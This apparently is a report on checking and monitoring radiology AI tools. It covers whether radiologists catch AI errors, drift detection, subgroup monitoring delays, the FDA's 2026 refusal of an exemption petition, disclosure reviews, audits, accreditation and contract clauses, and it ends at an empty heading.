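Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted one to three errors in half of the drafts for 20 chest CT scans. With a draft, three readers took a median of 435 seconds per report, compared with 573 without one. Their final reports also contained slightly fewer serious errors when they used drafts (an average of 0.27 against 0.38), but this difference could easily be chance. Only about 15 of the final reports began as drafts with planted errors. The researchers counted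 all the errors left in the final reports, which is less useful for testing oversight than the share of planted errors the readers removed.

Drafts also seem to make radiologists' performance more alike. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* reports that five radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 54% to 81% without drafts and from 71% to 81% with them. The group's highest specificity fell from 93% to 87%. The drafts probably helped the weaker readers but made the most specific one less accurate.

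### What routine logs can and can't show

Logs are easy to collect, and they record routine clinical work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied a US hospital system that introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. The researchers note that radiologists could have learned that the tool was usually right or could have stopped checking, and the override rate is consistent with both explanations.

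Measuring how closely radiologists looked at the alerts is not enough to judge their oversight. The logs recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. The groups that did this least (8% of alerts) and most (45%) both agreed with 81% of positive flags, while a group in between agreed with 91%.

Reading time is just as ambiguous. According to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025), five radiologists working with AI-drafted chest X-ray reports went from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds per case during a study, while the share of drafts they accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They could have become more skilled or more careless. Even looking at less of the image isn't always a bad sign. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that readers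 with AI spent less time on the unsuspicious parts of the breast and detected cancer more accurately.

A high override rate can mean that the tool is poor. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the AI's findings differed from the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 scans, and an independent radiologist sided with the report in all but two. As a rule of thumb, the radiologist Hugh Harvey suggests in Carey (2026), in *ECR*, that if everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI is the problem, and if only one person does, the problem may be that person. However, that person could also be the only one still checking the AI's findings.

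Some hospitals and trials have an expert settle disagreements between clinicians and the AI. In the LungIMPACT trial, experts reviewed 94% of the disagreements between an AI and the people reporting chest X-rays, according to *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Expert review is a good way to find correct flags that someone wrongly dismissed, but it can't detect automation bias, because a clinician who accepts a wrong output agrees with the AI, so the case isn't sent for review.

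*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* reports that radiologists who could consult a fracture tool disagreed with it in 144 of 1,143 cases. The tool was wrong in 68 cases and the radiologists in 76. These add up to 144, so the study recorded no case in which both were wrong, most likely because its reference standard counted agreement as correct. By that standard, the radiologists corrected all of the tool's errors. A hospital has to check a sample of the outputs its clinicians accepted to learn whether a low override rate is a good sign.

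### Do people behave the same way at work?

Radiologists in a study know that someone will mark their answers, and they have no patients waiting. They also see far more disease than usual. In the study with shifted ratings, half of the mammograms showed cancer. Harvard researcher Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss disease more often as it becomes rarer. According to an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure will probably compound the errors that automation bias causes.

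There is little direct evidence about workload. In the blood clot logs, radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts. The difference could be due to chance, and even a real one wouldn't show whether tired radiologists let more errors through. Sossavi and colleagues sensibly say that the comparison between conditions in their study should hold up, but that the correction rates shouldn't be read as estimates for a real screening programme.

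A hospital can measure its own correction rate, for example by having a random sample of reports read a second time, and shouldn't use a study's rate as a forecast. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) used second readings in a 12-hospital system where radiologists were using AI drafts in live care. Reviewers scored 800 reports, half from before the AI arrived, without knowing which had started as AI drafts. They found no difference in clinical accuracy between the two groups. Radiologists had formally corrected 17 of 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of 11,980 written without, but those counts include only mistakes that somebody noticed.

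To calculate a correction rate, the reviewers would have to score the original drafts as well. Suppose they check 1,000 reports and find that 100 of the drafts contained a serious error and that the radiologists corrected 80 of these errors. The correction rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 71% to 87%.

Random second readings work badly when the AI's errors are rare. If 0.6% of screened women have cancer and the tool finds 85% of the cancers, it misses fewer than one cancer per 1,000 women. A hospital would need about 110,000 second readings to collect 100 of those misses.

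A hospital can use seeded cases to test whether radiologists correct AI errors. It puts an old mammogram with a proven cancer into the normal queue, attaches an AI output that marks it as clear, and blocks the finished report from reaching any patient's record. It should never attach a deliberately wrong output to a current patient's scan. A radiologist given one seeded case a week would read 52 a year. Correcting 42 of them would give a correction rate of 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 89%. That is precise enough to identify a radiologist who corrects only 40%, but not to rank colleagues.

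Seeding takes radiologists' time away from real patients, and they may recognise a planted case if it has no earlier scans or medical history. The hospital should tell staff that it seeds cases, but not when. According to Carey, some radiologists already worry that their disagreements with AI could be used against them. Those who fear a bad score may start to overturn every AI output. To detect this, the hospital should also seed cases with correct outputs and measure how often radiologists overturn them.

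The pass mark could be based on how the same radiologists perform without AI. For example, their correction rate on cancers the tool missed could be required to be no more than ten points below the rate at which they find similar cancers unaided. The overturn rate would have a separate limit. The ten-point margin is illustrative, but the readers in Taib and colleagues' study, whose median sensitivity fell by 32 points, would fail under almost any margin a hospital might choose.

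## Do the checks still hold once the tool is in use?

A passed check stays valid only while the patients, scanners, software and working practices remain similar to those in the test. A hospital can notice some changes within a week, but it can take more than a year to confirm that a tool has started to miss more disease in a small group of patients.

### How a pass can expire

Drift is a change over time in patients, scanners or practice that can alter a model's performance. If a hospital buys new X-ray machines, their images may be sharper or brighter than any in the model's training data. The mix of patients can also change, for instance when a nearby emergency department closes.

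Sometimes the images look the same but the patient outcomes associated with them change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained, before there was a vaccine, to predict deaths from COVID-19. Once most people had been vaccinated, it would badly overestimate the risk.

Hospitals can also start using a tool on patients it was not meant for, which *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* calls practice shift. For example, if a hospital starts using an emergency triage tool on routine outpatients, the disease it looks for will probably be rarer, so a smaller share of its flags will be correct.

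Software updates are another cause. The RSNA (2026) warns that even minor changes to an algorithm or its input data can affect the output in a clinically meaningful way. An update to the scanner can therefore matter as much as an update to the AI, and the AI company may not know about it.

### Inputs, outputs and errors

| What the hospital monitors | Examples | Reference standard needed? | What it can show |
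|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner type, image brightness, share of patients from each group | No | Whether the original test results still apply to these patients |
| Outputs | Share of images flagged in each group, share of flags that radiologists reject | No | An early warning about fairness or human oversight, but no proof |
| Errors | Sensitivity in each group, share of the tool's mistakes that radiologists correct | Yes | Whether the tool is still accurate and fair, and whether oversight works |

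None of these measures tests whether the model leaks its training data. Leakage depends on how the company trained the model, so an auditor should repeat the privacy attacks whenever the company retrains it. For transparency, monitoring errors shows whether the figures on the model card are still accurate.

Input and output monitoring are popular because they are cheap and fast, whereas a reference standard may take weeks or months to arrive and expert readings cost money.

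### Testing whether new images differ from old ones

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared three ways of detecting drift on 130,486 photographs of the retina. They first trained a model to find diabetic eye disease. Its sensitivity ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, although the lowest figure comes from a group with only 261 test images. If these gaps are real, a change in the mix of patients would change the tool's overall sensitivity.

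The best of the three methods trains a second network to tell new images from old ones. If the network beats chance on images it has not seen before, the two sets differ in some way. With 500 images from each set for training and 500 for testing, this method always detected the simulated changes in image quality and in whether patients had other conditions. A change in the mix of male and female patients was much harder to detect, and the method missed it about a fifth of the time even with 30,000 training images.

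All three methods were better at detecting a switch to an ethnic group that was rare in the original data. This is encouraging for fairness, but the ethnicity tests simulated extreme changes, in which every new image came from a single group. In a real hospital, a group is more likely to grow from 20% to 25% of patients, and Koch and colleagues found that weaker shifts were harder to detect.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied a real change, the arrival of COVID-19 at a hospital system near Toronto. It used 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 and a model for detecting 14 findings. The model's average AUC hardly changed, but a test that compared both the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected the start of the first wave and, after a delay, its end.

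The AUC may have stayed flat because the model coped well with the new patients, or because the labels could not have revealed a problem. The labels came from software that extracted the 14 findings from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not one of those findings.

Kore and colleagues also simulated smaller changes, using 4,000 images in each set. They detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. They could not explain the difference. The test detected a 40% increase in men with 4,000 images, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

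Drift tests can also show that a hospital's accuracy checks are out of date. Suppose a tool's sensitivity is 90% in group A and 80% in group B, and 80% of the hospital's sick patients come from group A. Its overall sensitivity is 88%. If the mix shifts so that half of the sick patients come from each group, overall sensitivity drops to 85%, but a hospital that still drew 80% of its sample from group A would keep measuring 88%.

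### Why an alarm is not evidence of harm

A drift test can detect a change that has little effect on the model's outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them, and ran two public models on the results. A monitor of the models' internal features flagged 97% of the changes, while a monitor of their outputs flagged only 52%.

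The researchers then changed the internal features in a way that mathematically could not affect the models' answers. The feature monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. A hospital that suspended the tool after every feature alarm would sometimes suspend it when the tool's answers had not changed.

The best signal for predicting harm depended on how harm was defined. A shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the accuracy of those probabilities would worsen, but a feature-based signal was better at predicting a loss of AUC. Both models had fallen below the study's minimum AUC of 0.75 before the experiment began, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial product, although the six-alarm result does not depend on how good the models were.

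Harm can also occur without an alarm. If an update raises the operating point, the tool will miss more disease, but a monitor that checks only the images will not detect the change.

### Control charts on the flag rate

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. The invented hospital from the earlier sections now takes 1,000 X-rays a week, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. As before, 10% of group A's images and 5% of group B's show disease. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, the tool flags about 172 images a week. Chance alone makes that number vary, so the limits are usually set three standard deviations either side, which here means about 136 and 208.

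This chart is good at catching large faults. If a new scanner doubled the false alarms, the tool would flag about 263 images a week and the chart would signal a problem at once. But the chart can easily overlook missed disease. If the tool stopped finding any disease in group B, the weekly total would fall only from 172 to 163, well within the limits.

A separate chart for group B does only slightly better. Its flags would fall from 28 a week to 19, but the lower limit is about 13, so the count would cross it in only about one week in eleven. Charts that add up small deviations over several weeks would detect the drop sooner.

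Narrower limits also shorten the delay, but they cause more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, a chart with weekly points gives a false alarm about once every seven years. At two standard deviations, it gives two or three a year, so a hospital with ten such charts would have to investigate about 24 a year.

Even when an alarm correctly detects a change, the cause may be unclear. More flags could mean that a scanner is faulty, or that it is a bad flu season and the tool is working perfectly. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* therefore recommends that hospitals look for the cause before deciding whether to correct anything. Hospitals also need to decide in advance who can switch the tool off. Marcus Schabacker, who runs the US patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, asked hospitals in November who has that authority, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI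 says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

### Re-reading a sample

To measure errors, someone has to establish the right answer for at least some of the images. In an interview in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes a way to do this at scale. A language model compares the radiologists' reports with the AI's outputs. A radiologist then re-reads some of the cases where the two agreed and some where they disagreed, and the company extrapolates to the rest.

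Suppose the AI and the report agree in 900 cases and disagree in 100. A radiologist re-reads all 100 disagreements and finds that the AI was wrong in 60. The radiologist also re-reads 90 of the agreements and finds 2 errors, which suggests about 20 among all 900. The estimated total is 80 errors, a quarter of them in cases where the AI and the report agreed.

That estimate is rough, since 2 errors in 90 cases could mean anywhere from about 5 to 70 errors among the 900. But leaving out the agreements would be worse, because it would hide every case in which a radiologist followed the AI's mistake.

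### How long harm to one group can go unnoticed

Errors in a small group barely affect the totals. The invented hospital has 90 sick patients a week, 80 in group A and 10 in group B. If sensitivity in group B falls from 90% to 80%, overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 88.9%. If the tool also finds one more sick patient a week in group A, overall sensitivity stays at 90%. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, warns that stable totals can hide drift in vulnerable groups and recommends monitoring by subgroup.

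Subgroup monitoring is slow, however, because only diseased cases count towards sensitivity. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the hospital needs n diseased cases:

n = (1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 69

Group B supplies ten images a week. The table shows how long the hospital has to wait if experts re-read every image or a random tenth of them.

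| Group and fall in sensitivity | Diseased cases needed | Every image re-read | One in ten re-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, 90% to 70% | 20 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Group B, 90% to 80% | 69 | 7 weeks | 69 weeks |
| Group B, 90% to 85% | 252 | 25 weeks | Nearly 5 years |
| Group A, 90% to 80% | 69 | Under a week | 9 weeks |

In the second row, the tool misses one extra sick patient in group B each week. It would miss about 7 extra patients before the hospital had enough evidence of the fall in performance if the hospital re-read every image, and about 69 if it re-read one in ten. The hospital would detect the same fall in group A about eight times sooner, so a monitoring plan that treats every image alike protects the larger group better.

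The hospital can shorten this wait without paying for more readings. Re-reading one in ten of all images takes 100 readings a week. If the hospital used all 100 for group B, it would have 69 diseased cases in 14 weeks instead of 69 weeks, but it would learn nothing about group A during that time. Alternating between the groups would be a reasonable compromise.

The real delays are likely to be longer than those in the table, which assumes that the hospital knows the original sensitivity was 90%. If that figure came from a test with only 100 diseased cases, it is uncertain. The table also assumes a single test at the end. A hospital that tested every week and acted on the first bad result would have more false alarms, and correcting for this takes more cases. For some diseases the correct diagnosis also comes late, such as when a cancer the tool missed is found only at the next screening.

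### Should some checks move to after the sale?

These delays matter for a dispute over whether monitoring can replace some of the testing before sale. In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of detection, diagnosis and triage software from 510(k) review. Under the proposal, described in FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), a company would need an earlier clearance for a related type of product, and would have to monitor the new one after sale, train its users and meet transparency requirements. Existing rules on quality systems and on each type of device would still apply.

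Harrison.ai argued that repeated reviews keep useful tools from patients. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company puts AI's share of US diagnostic radiology tasks at about 1%, far below the level in Europe and Asia-Pacific. It also points to rural hospitals, where it may take a long time for a radiologist to read an X-ray taken at night. The company would profit from faster approval, but such delays do harm patients.

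The idea had failed once before. In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration proposed ending 510(k) review for a range of products, including AI software. The Biden administration dropped the plan that April, saying it lacked "adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*.

The RSNA opposed Harrison.ai's petition. It said that imaging AI can fail unnoticed, because a missed finding does not look like a malfunction, and that systems for monitoring AI after sale are underdeveloped. It also doubted that companies could monitor their own products well enough, since hospitals often run several AI tools at once and no single vendor can see how they interact.

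The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) did not take a side, but listed changes it would want if the FDA agreed to the exemption. Companies could sell exempted products only to hospitals that had committed to sending performance data to an independent national registry. The public could read summaries of each monitoring plan and its results, and the FDA would conduct random audits. The ACR also said that the FDA's existing database of device problems is inadequate for this purpose because it relies on complaints, and a radiologist who disagrees with an AI tool usually writes the correct finding in the report without filing one.

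The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. One of its criteria for exemptions is whether users can readily detect changes in a device before those changes cause harm. Harrison.ai said radiologists could detect them by looking at the images. Carey reports that the FDA replied that the true diagnosis may become known only after the tool has contributed to a wrong one. The agency also objected that each company would decide what its own monitoring plan required, and that the petition gave the FDA no way to evaluate those plans.

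Harrison.ai had also pointed to the small number of reported injuries and other adverse events. According to Aguilar's *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (2026), the FDA answered that false positives and similar failures are not recorded as adverse events, and that its own reviews may be one reason for the low numbers.

The FDA thinks its holds on earlier applications show that experienced companies still submit weak evidence. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* treats them as a sign that the agency should reconsider its demands, and supports a proposal to rely mainly on tests of the software alone instead of reader studies. The ACR partly agreed, suggesting that reader studies may matter less if every user is qualified to read the images unaided. The mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues is evidence against the ACR's suggestion, because the AI's misses seemed to mislead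 even experienced readers.

The FDA has the better argument for now. If a tool finds only 80% of the disease in group B, a company can discover this before sale by running it on stored images, with no risk to patients. A hospital that re-reads one image in ten would need over a year to find the same gap. Premarket review can't replace monitoring, though, because no test can include a scanner that a hospital will buy three years later. The FDA suggested that companies use change control plans to get advance permission for updates. The RSNA wants to make these plans mandatory and to let hospitals as well as vendors report problems directly to the FDA.

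### Should every hospital retest the tool?

A local acceptance test makes sense because a model's performance can collapse at a new site, as it did when Chapagai and colleagues tried one of their models at Stanford. The RSNA says many radiology practices find that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients.

The main objection is cost. According to the ACR, US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large hospitals may be able to absorb the cost, but most practices, especially small ones, will have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. Small practices also see too few patients to measure sensitivity precisely, let alone compare it across subgroups.

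A short test is still useful if the hospital uses it only to look for large faults. Suppose a hospital runs the tool on 20 archived X-rays with confirmed disease and rejects it if it detects disease in 15 or fewer. A tool with 90% sensitivity would fail by bad luck about 4% of the time, and one with 50% sensitivity would fail 99% of the time. But a tool with 80% sensitivity would fail only 37% of the time, so a pass doesn't show that the tool is good. The hospital should also include some healthy images to check for false alarms.

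The hospital can then keep those images and run them again after every update. This takes little work, and if the tool misses a case it used to find, the update is the likely cause. The RSNA wants practices to have long-term access to old versions of the software, partly to make such comparisons. Old images can't reveal a problem with a new scanner, so the hospital also needs to test some recent ones when its equipment changes.

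It probably makes sense for every hospital to run a short test like this, and for larger groups of hospitals to share the work of measuring subgroups.

### What shared registries can add

In December 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI (Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026)). The ACR also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares each site's results with national benchmarks. It wants registries to report performance by patient subgroup and by technical factors too.

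Pooling data across hospitals shortens the delay. Ten hospitals like the invented one would together have 100 diseased group B patients a week. Re-reading one image in ten would reveal a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% in about 7 weeks instead of 69. This works if the tool gets worse everywhere at once, for instance after a bad update. If only one of the ten hospitals has a problem, pooled sensitivity falls only from 90% to 89%, and the registry can find the cause only by looking at each site separately.

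A benchmark also depends on how the hospitals establish the right answers. If they all use their radiologists' reports as the reference standard, a hospital whose radiologists accept every AI result will appear to have a nearly perfect tool. A registry could correct for this by having each site re-read a few cases in which the AI and the report agreed.

Other monitoring schemes are at an earlier stage. In December ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to help build the framework, and gave no timetable. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI.

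Some companies offer monitoring of their own products. In November, Lunit introduced a service that shows hospitals how its breast imaging AI performs over time, according to Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026). This may be the easiest option for a small clinic, but a company has little incentive to look hard for faults in its own product. The ACR also has an interest, since it proposed requiring registry membership for exempted products and named its own registry as an example. However, its proposal would let companies use any qualified national registry independent of the manufacturer.

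## Who carries out these checks, and how often are they done?

Developers carry out most of the checks, usually before a tool is sold, and outsiders can rarely see the results broken down by patient group. In a large review of published studies of commercial radiology AI, only about one study in seven reported both the size of each patient group and the tool's performance in it.

### What the public record contains

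Five recent reviews counted what companies and researchers disclose. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examines 545 studies of 252 products. Three others used the FDA's public summaries, about three quarters of which concern radiology. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) covers 903 devices listed by August 2024. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 devices cleared by July 2023. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers only the 168 devices authorised in 2024. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology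 software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) is based on the package inserts of 20 radiology products approved in Japan by the end of 2024.

| Review | Described the patients | Gave information or results by subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 392 of 545 studies (72%) | 77 of 545 with patient numbers (14%), and 6 more without |
| Windecker and colleagues | Not counted separately | By sex for 145 of 505 devices with a clinical study (29%), by age for 117 (23%) |
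| Lin and colleagues | 31 of 691 devices (4%) | 60 of 691 (9%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | Sex for 73 of 168 devices (43%), race or ethnicity for 26 (15%) | Not counted |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | None of 20 gave age, sex and ethnicity together | None by age, sex or ethnicity |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Windecker and colleagues counted subgroup information only among the 505 devices whose companies had reported a clinical study. Companies stated that there had been no such study for another 218 devices and did not specify for the remaining 180. The figure for sex falls to 16% when calculated across all 903 devices. Some of the summaries counted in that figure may also have given only the numbers of men and women, whereas Lin and colleagues looked for separate performance results.

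Results by race or ethnicity are the rarest. Walston and colleagues found them in 9 of 545 studies, and Lin and colleagues in 17 of 691 summaries.

Less is known about Europe because it has no dedicated public list of AI devices approved for sale, as Windecker and colleagues noted in 2025. The best substitute is the Health AI Register, an independent database of such products. Walston and colleagues took 306 of their studies from it. Of these, 48 (16%) reported performance for at least one subgroup, and 7 (2%) reported it by race or ethnicity. These are published studies, so they don't show what companies tell hospitals or notified bodies in private.

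Lin and colleagues found that disclosure of subgroup results to the FDA rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19% of those cleared later. Walston and colleagues found no clear trend in reporting in published studies, but their estimate is compatible with anything from a slight decline to a 13% yearly rise in the odds.

None of the five reviews counted privacy attacks, tests of explanations, or tests of whether clinicians correct the tool's mistakes. The closest figure is for cybersecurity, which 91 of the 168 summaries from 2024 mentioned, but that concerns break-ins rather than what the model itself leaks. These records therefore don't show how often companies run these three checks.

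### A missing result doesn't mean a missing test

A company may test every subgroup without publishing the results. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that applications to the FDA contain subgroup analyses by age, sex, race, scanner and type of disease, which the agency mostly uses to decide what the product's label should say. Ever Fortune.AI's public summary, for example, reports that the company's tube-checking tool did well across subgroups but gives no figures. The 9% that Lin and colleagues found is therefore a minimum for how often companies test subgroups.

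For a hospital, though, an unpublished test is of little use. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the worst sensitivity a subgroup could have, given only the overall figure:

minimum subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of diseased patients

Studies of one chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If women were also 47% of those with disease, the tool could have found only 66% of the disease in women. Overall sensitivity guarantees much less about small groups. In the invented hospital, group B has 100 of the 900 sick patients, so the tool could have an overall sensitivity of 90% and find only 10 of those 100. Both results are unlikely worst cases, but the overall figures don't rule them out.

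An unreported check may still protect patients if a regulator has seen it, but it isn't auditable. Lin and colleagues found that companies had put testing or validation data online for only 79 of the 691 devices. A Japanese package insert for a tool that searches for similar past cases states that the product met a success criterion of 70% on 30 cases, but doesn't give the result.

### Who can see what

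| Auditor | Can see | Usually can't see | Best placed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the training data, every version and every failed test | What clinicians in each hospital do with the output | Privacy leakage |
| Regulator or notified body | The company's file and its answers to questions | Tests the company left out | Whether the company met criteria it set in advance |
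| Hospital | Its own images, later diagnoses and its clinicians' responses | The training data and other hospitals' results | Human oversight and local accuracy |
| Independent laboratory | The tool's output on images the company has never had | The training data and clinicians at work | Fairness, and comparisons between products |
| Academic group | Published studies and whatever companies or hospitals share | Most of the rest | Kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for |

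No single auditor can run all the checks in this report. A laboratory with 10,000 well-labelled X-rays can measure sensitivity in each subgroup, but it can't run the standard privacy attack without the training images, and it has no radiologists who use the tool every day. A hospital has those radiologists but too few patients from small subgroups to measure sensitivity in each one.

The developer has the best access to the product and the strongest reason to be lenient. Independent testers have less reason to be lenient, but they often need the company's permission to run a test. Only eight of the 25 companies invited to the London test of eye-screening products took part. A regulator or a large buyer could fix this by making participation a condition of sale or purchase.

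Independent tests can find practical faults as well as inaccurate results. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, a paper on a breast screening product in the UK, recommends that future studies report how many images the tool rejects, because a screening service has to read those without it. Auditors also need detailed records, not just access to the tool. *Machine Learning for Health* points out that they can't test whether a model works with a different scanner if the records don't show which scanner produced each image.

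### The medical algorithmic audit

Most of the checks so far start with a known worry, such as missed disease in women. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, proposed a method for finding errors that nobody has yet named. Its main steps, applied here to the invented hospital's triage tool, are:

1. Start from the clinical task and list the errors that would matter. For triage, the worst is a collapsed lung that the tool leaves at the back of the queue.
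2. Map everything that could contribute to such an error, including the scanner, the software that resizes the image, the model, the operating point and the radiologist's screen.
3. Work out the consequences. A missed flag may cost ten minutes on a weekday afternoon and several hours on a Sunday night.
4. Collect the evidence, such as data sets, earlier test results and the documents that describe the tool.
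5. Test the tool in three ways. Exploratory error analysis looks through its mistakes for anything they have in common. Subgroup testing measures performance in groups chosen beforehand. Adversarial testing deliberately tries to make the tool fail.
6. Decide how to reduce the risks that turn up, and keep a record of the decision and any later changes to the tool.

Suppose the exploratory analysis finds that 12 of the tool's 20 missed collapsed lungs were in patients who already had a chest drain. This pattern is worth following up, but it is weak evidence because an auditor who compares mistakes on dozens of features will find some patterns by chance. The next step is to collect new X-rays of patients with drains and measure the tool's sensitivity on them, with a pass mark set in advance. So the audit is best seen as a way to decide which checks to run. Two competent auditors might find different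 faults, and the method itself has no pass mark.

Liu and colleagues wanted developers and users to share responsibility for audits and to report problems to each other. *Beyond ideals* likewise describes the auditor as a developer or a user, such as a doctor. This makes sense for finding faults, because the developer knows the model and the hospital knows the patients. But neither is a disinterested third party. For example, a hospital that has just spent a lot on a tool may be reluctant to find that it doesn't work.

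The best-known example is an audit by Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues of a model for detecting hip fractures. *Holding artificial intelligence to account*, a 2022 editorial in The Lancet Digital Health, reports that the audit found lower sensitivity at the operating point chosen beforehand, as well as several "failure modes", conditions in which the model repeatedly failed. The researchers found these problems before the model reached patients.

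There is little evidence that auditors routinely use the full method. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a plan for a systematic review that will count how many randomised trials report subgroup and exploratory error analysis, which would at least show how common those two tests are. Some hospitals have built their own processes. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes one at Duke Health in the US, where an algorithm has to pass checkpoints during its development and use. One phase is a "silent evaluation", a trial on current patients in which the output doesn't affect their care.

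### What the new US accreditation will assess

The American College of Radiology (ACR) will begin its AI accreditation programme with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News. The programme will accredit facilities, not products, and will cover some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate. It builds on the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a guideline that the ACR wrote with an imaging informatics society. The table sorts the areas that the programme will assess and takes its details from the guideline. The final accreditation criteria could differ.

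| Area | What a facility should have | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | An oversight group that includes an imaging physician, keeps minutes and sets criteria for withdrawing a tool | Procedure |
| Inventory | An up-to-date list of the tools and versions in use | Procedure |
| Security and privacy | Access controls and logs of the data each tool uses | Procedure |
| Technical integration | A reliable route for images to the tool and for results back to the right record | Procedure, though error rates are measurable |
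| Staff training | Training records, with more training after each new version | Procedure |
| Local acceptance testing | Results on local images, judged by measures agreed beforehand | Measured performance, with a pass mark the facility chooses |
| Monitoring | Regular reports on accuracy, calibration, drift and subgroups | Measured performance, with no set limit |

Five of the seven areas are procedures. The other two require measurement, but the guideline sets no numerical pass mark for either. A hospital that set its minimum sensitivity at 60% and measured 65% would have followed the guideline, unless a reviewer objected that 60% was too low. The guideline states that it is an educational tool and not a legal standard of care.

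The programme should still be a clear improvement on the ACR's earlier scheme, ARCH-AI, which recognises facilities that attest to having the right procedures, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. Accreditation reviewers could ask for the acceptance test itself and see whether the hospital switched on a tool that had failed. The ACR plans to retire the ARCH-AI designation once accreditation exists, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

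Reviewers could also use the American College of Radiology (ACR) registry to make up for the lack of pass marks. The ACR says the registry collects the AI's results along with anonymised patient demographics and the output of radiology reports. If most sites using a given product measured a sensitivity of about 90%, a reviewer could reasonably ask a site that accepted 65% to explain why.

### Writing the right to test into a contract

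A hospital has the most influence over a company just before it signs. Runquist offers US health systems a checklist for auditing a product's fairness before purchase, along with sample contract clauses. The ACR's guideline encourages manufacturers to share subgroup results and to point out any subgroup whose performance changes in a new version. A contract can turn that encouragement into an obligation. Useful terms would include:

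- the right to run the hospital's own images through the tool before payment and after every update
- access to the model's scores, because flags alone don't allow the hospital to measure AUC or calibration
- notice of each new version before it goes live, with results for each subgroup
- the right to share test results with other hospitals and to publish them
- the right to leave without penalty if the tool fails an agreed check

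The last term needs careful wording. If the hospital could leave the contract unless the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was above 80% in each group, few companies would sign. Group B has only 100 diseased images, so the tool would have to find at least 88 of them. A tool with a true sensitivity of 85% would fail to do so about three times out of four.

The hospital could instead reserve the right to leave if the *upper* end of the interval is below 80%, which happens when the tool finds 72 or fewer. The tool with 85% sensitivity would then almost never fail by chance, while one with 65% would fail more than nine times out of ten. This rule would miss a moderate shortfall, so it suits a contract better than an approval decision, where the company should have to prove that the tool works.

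### Should the test images be secret?

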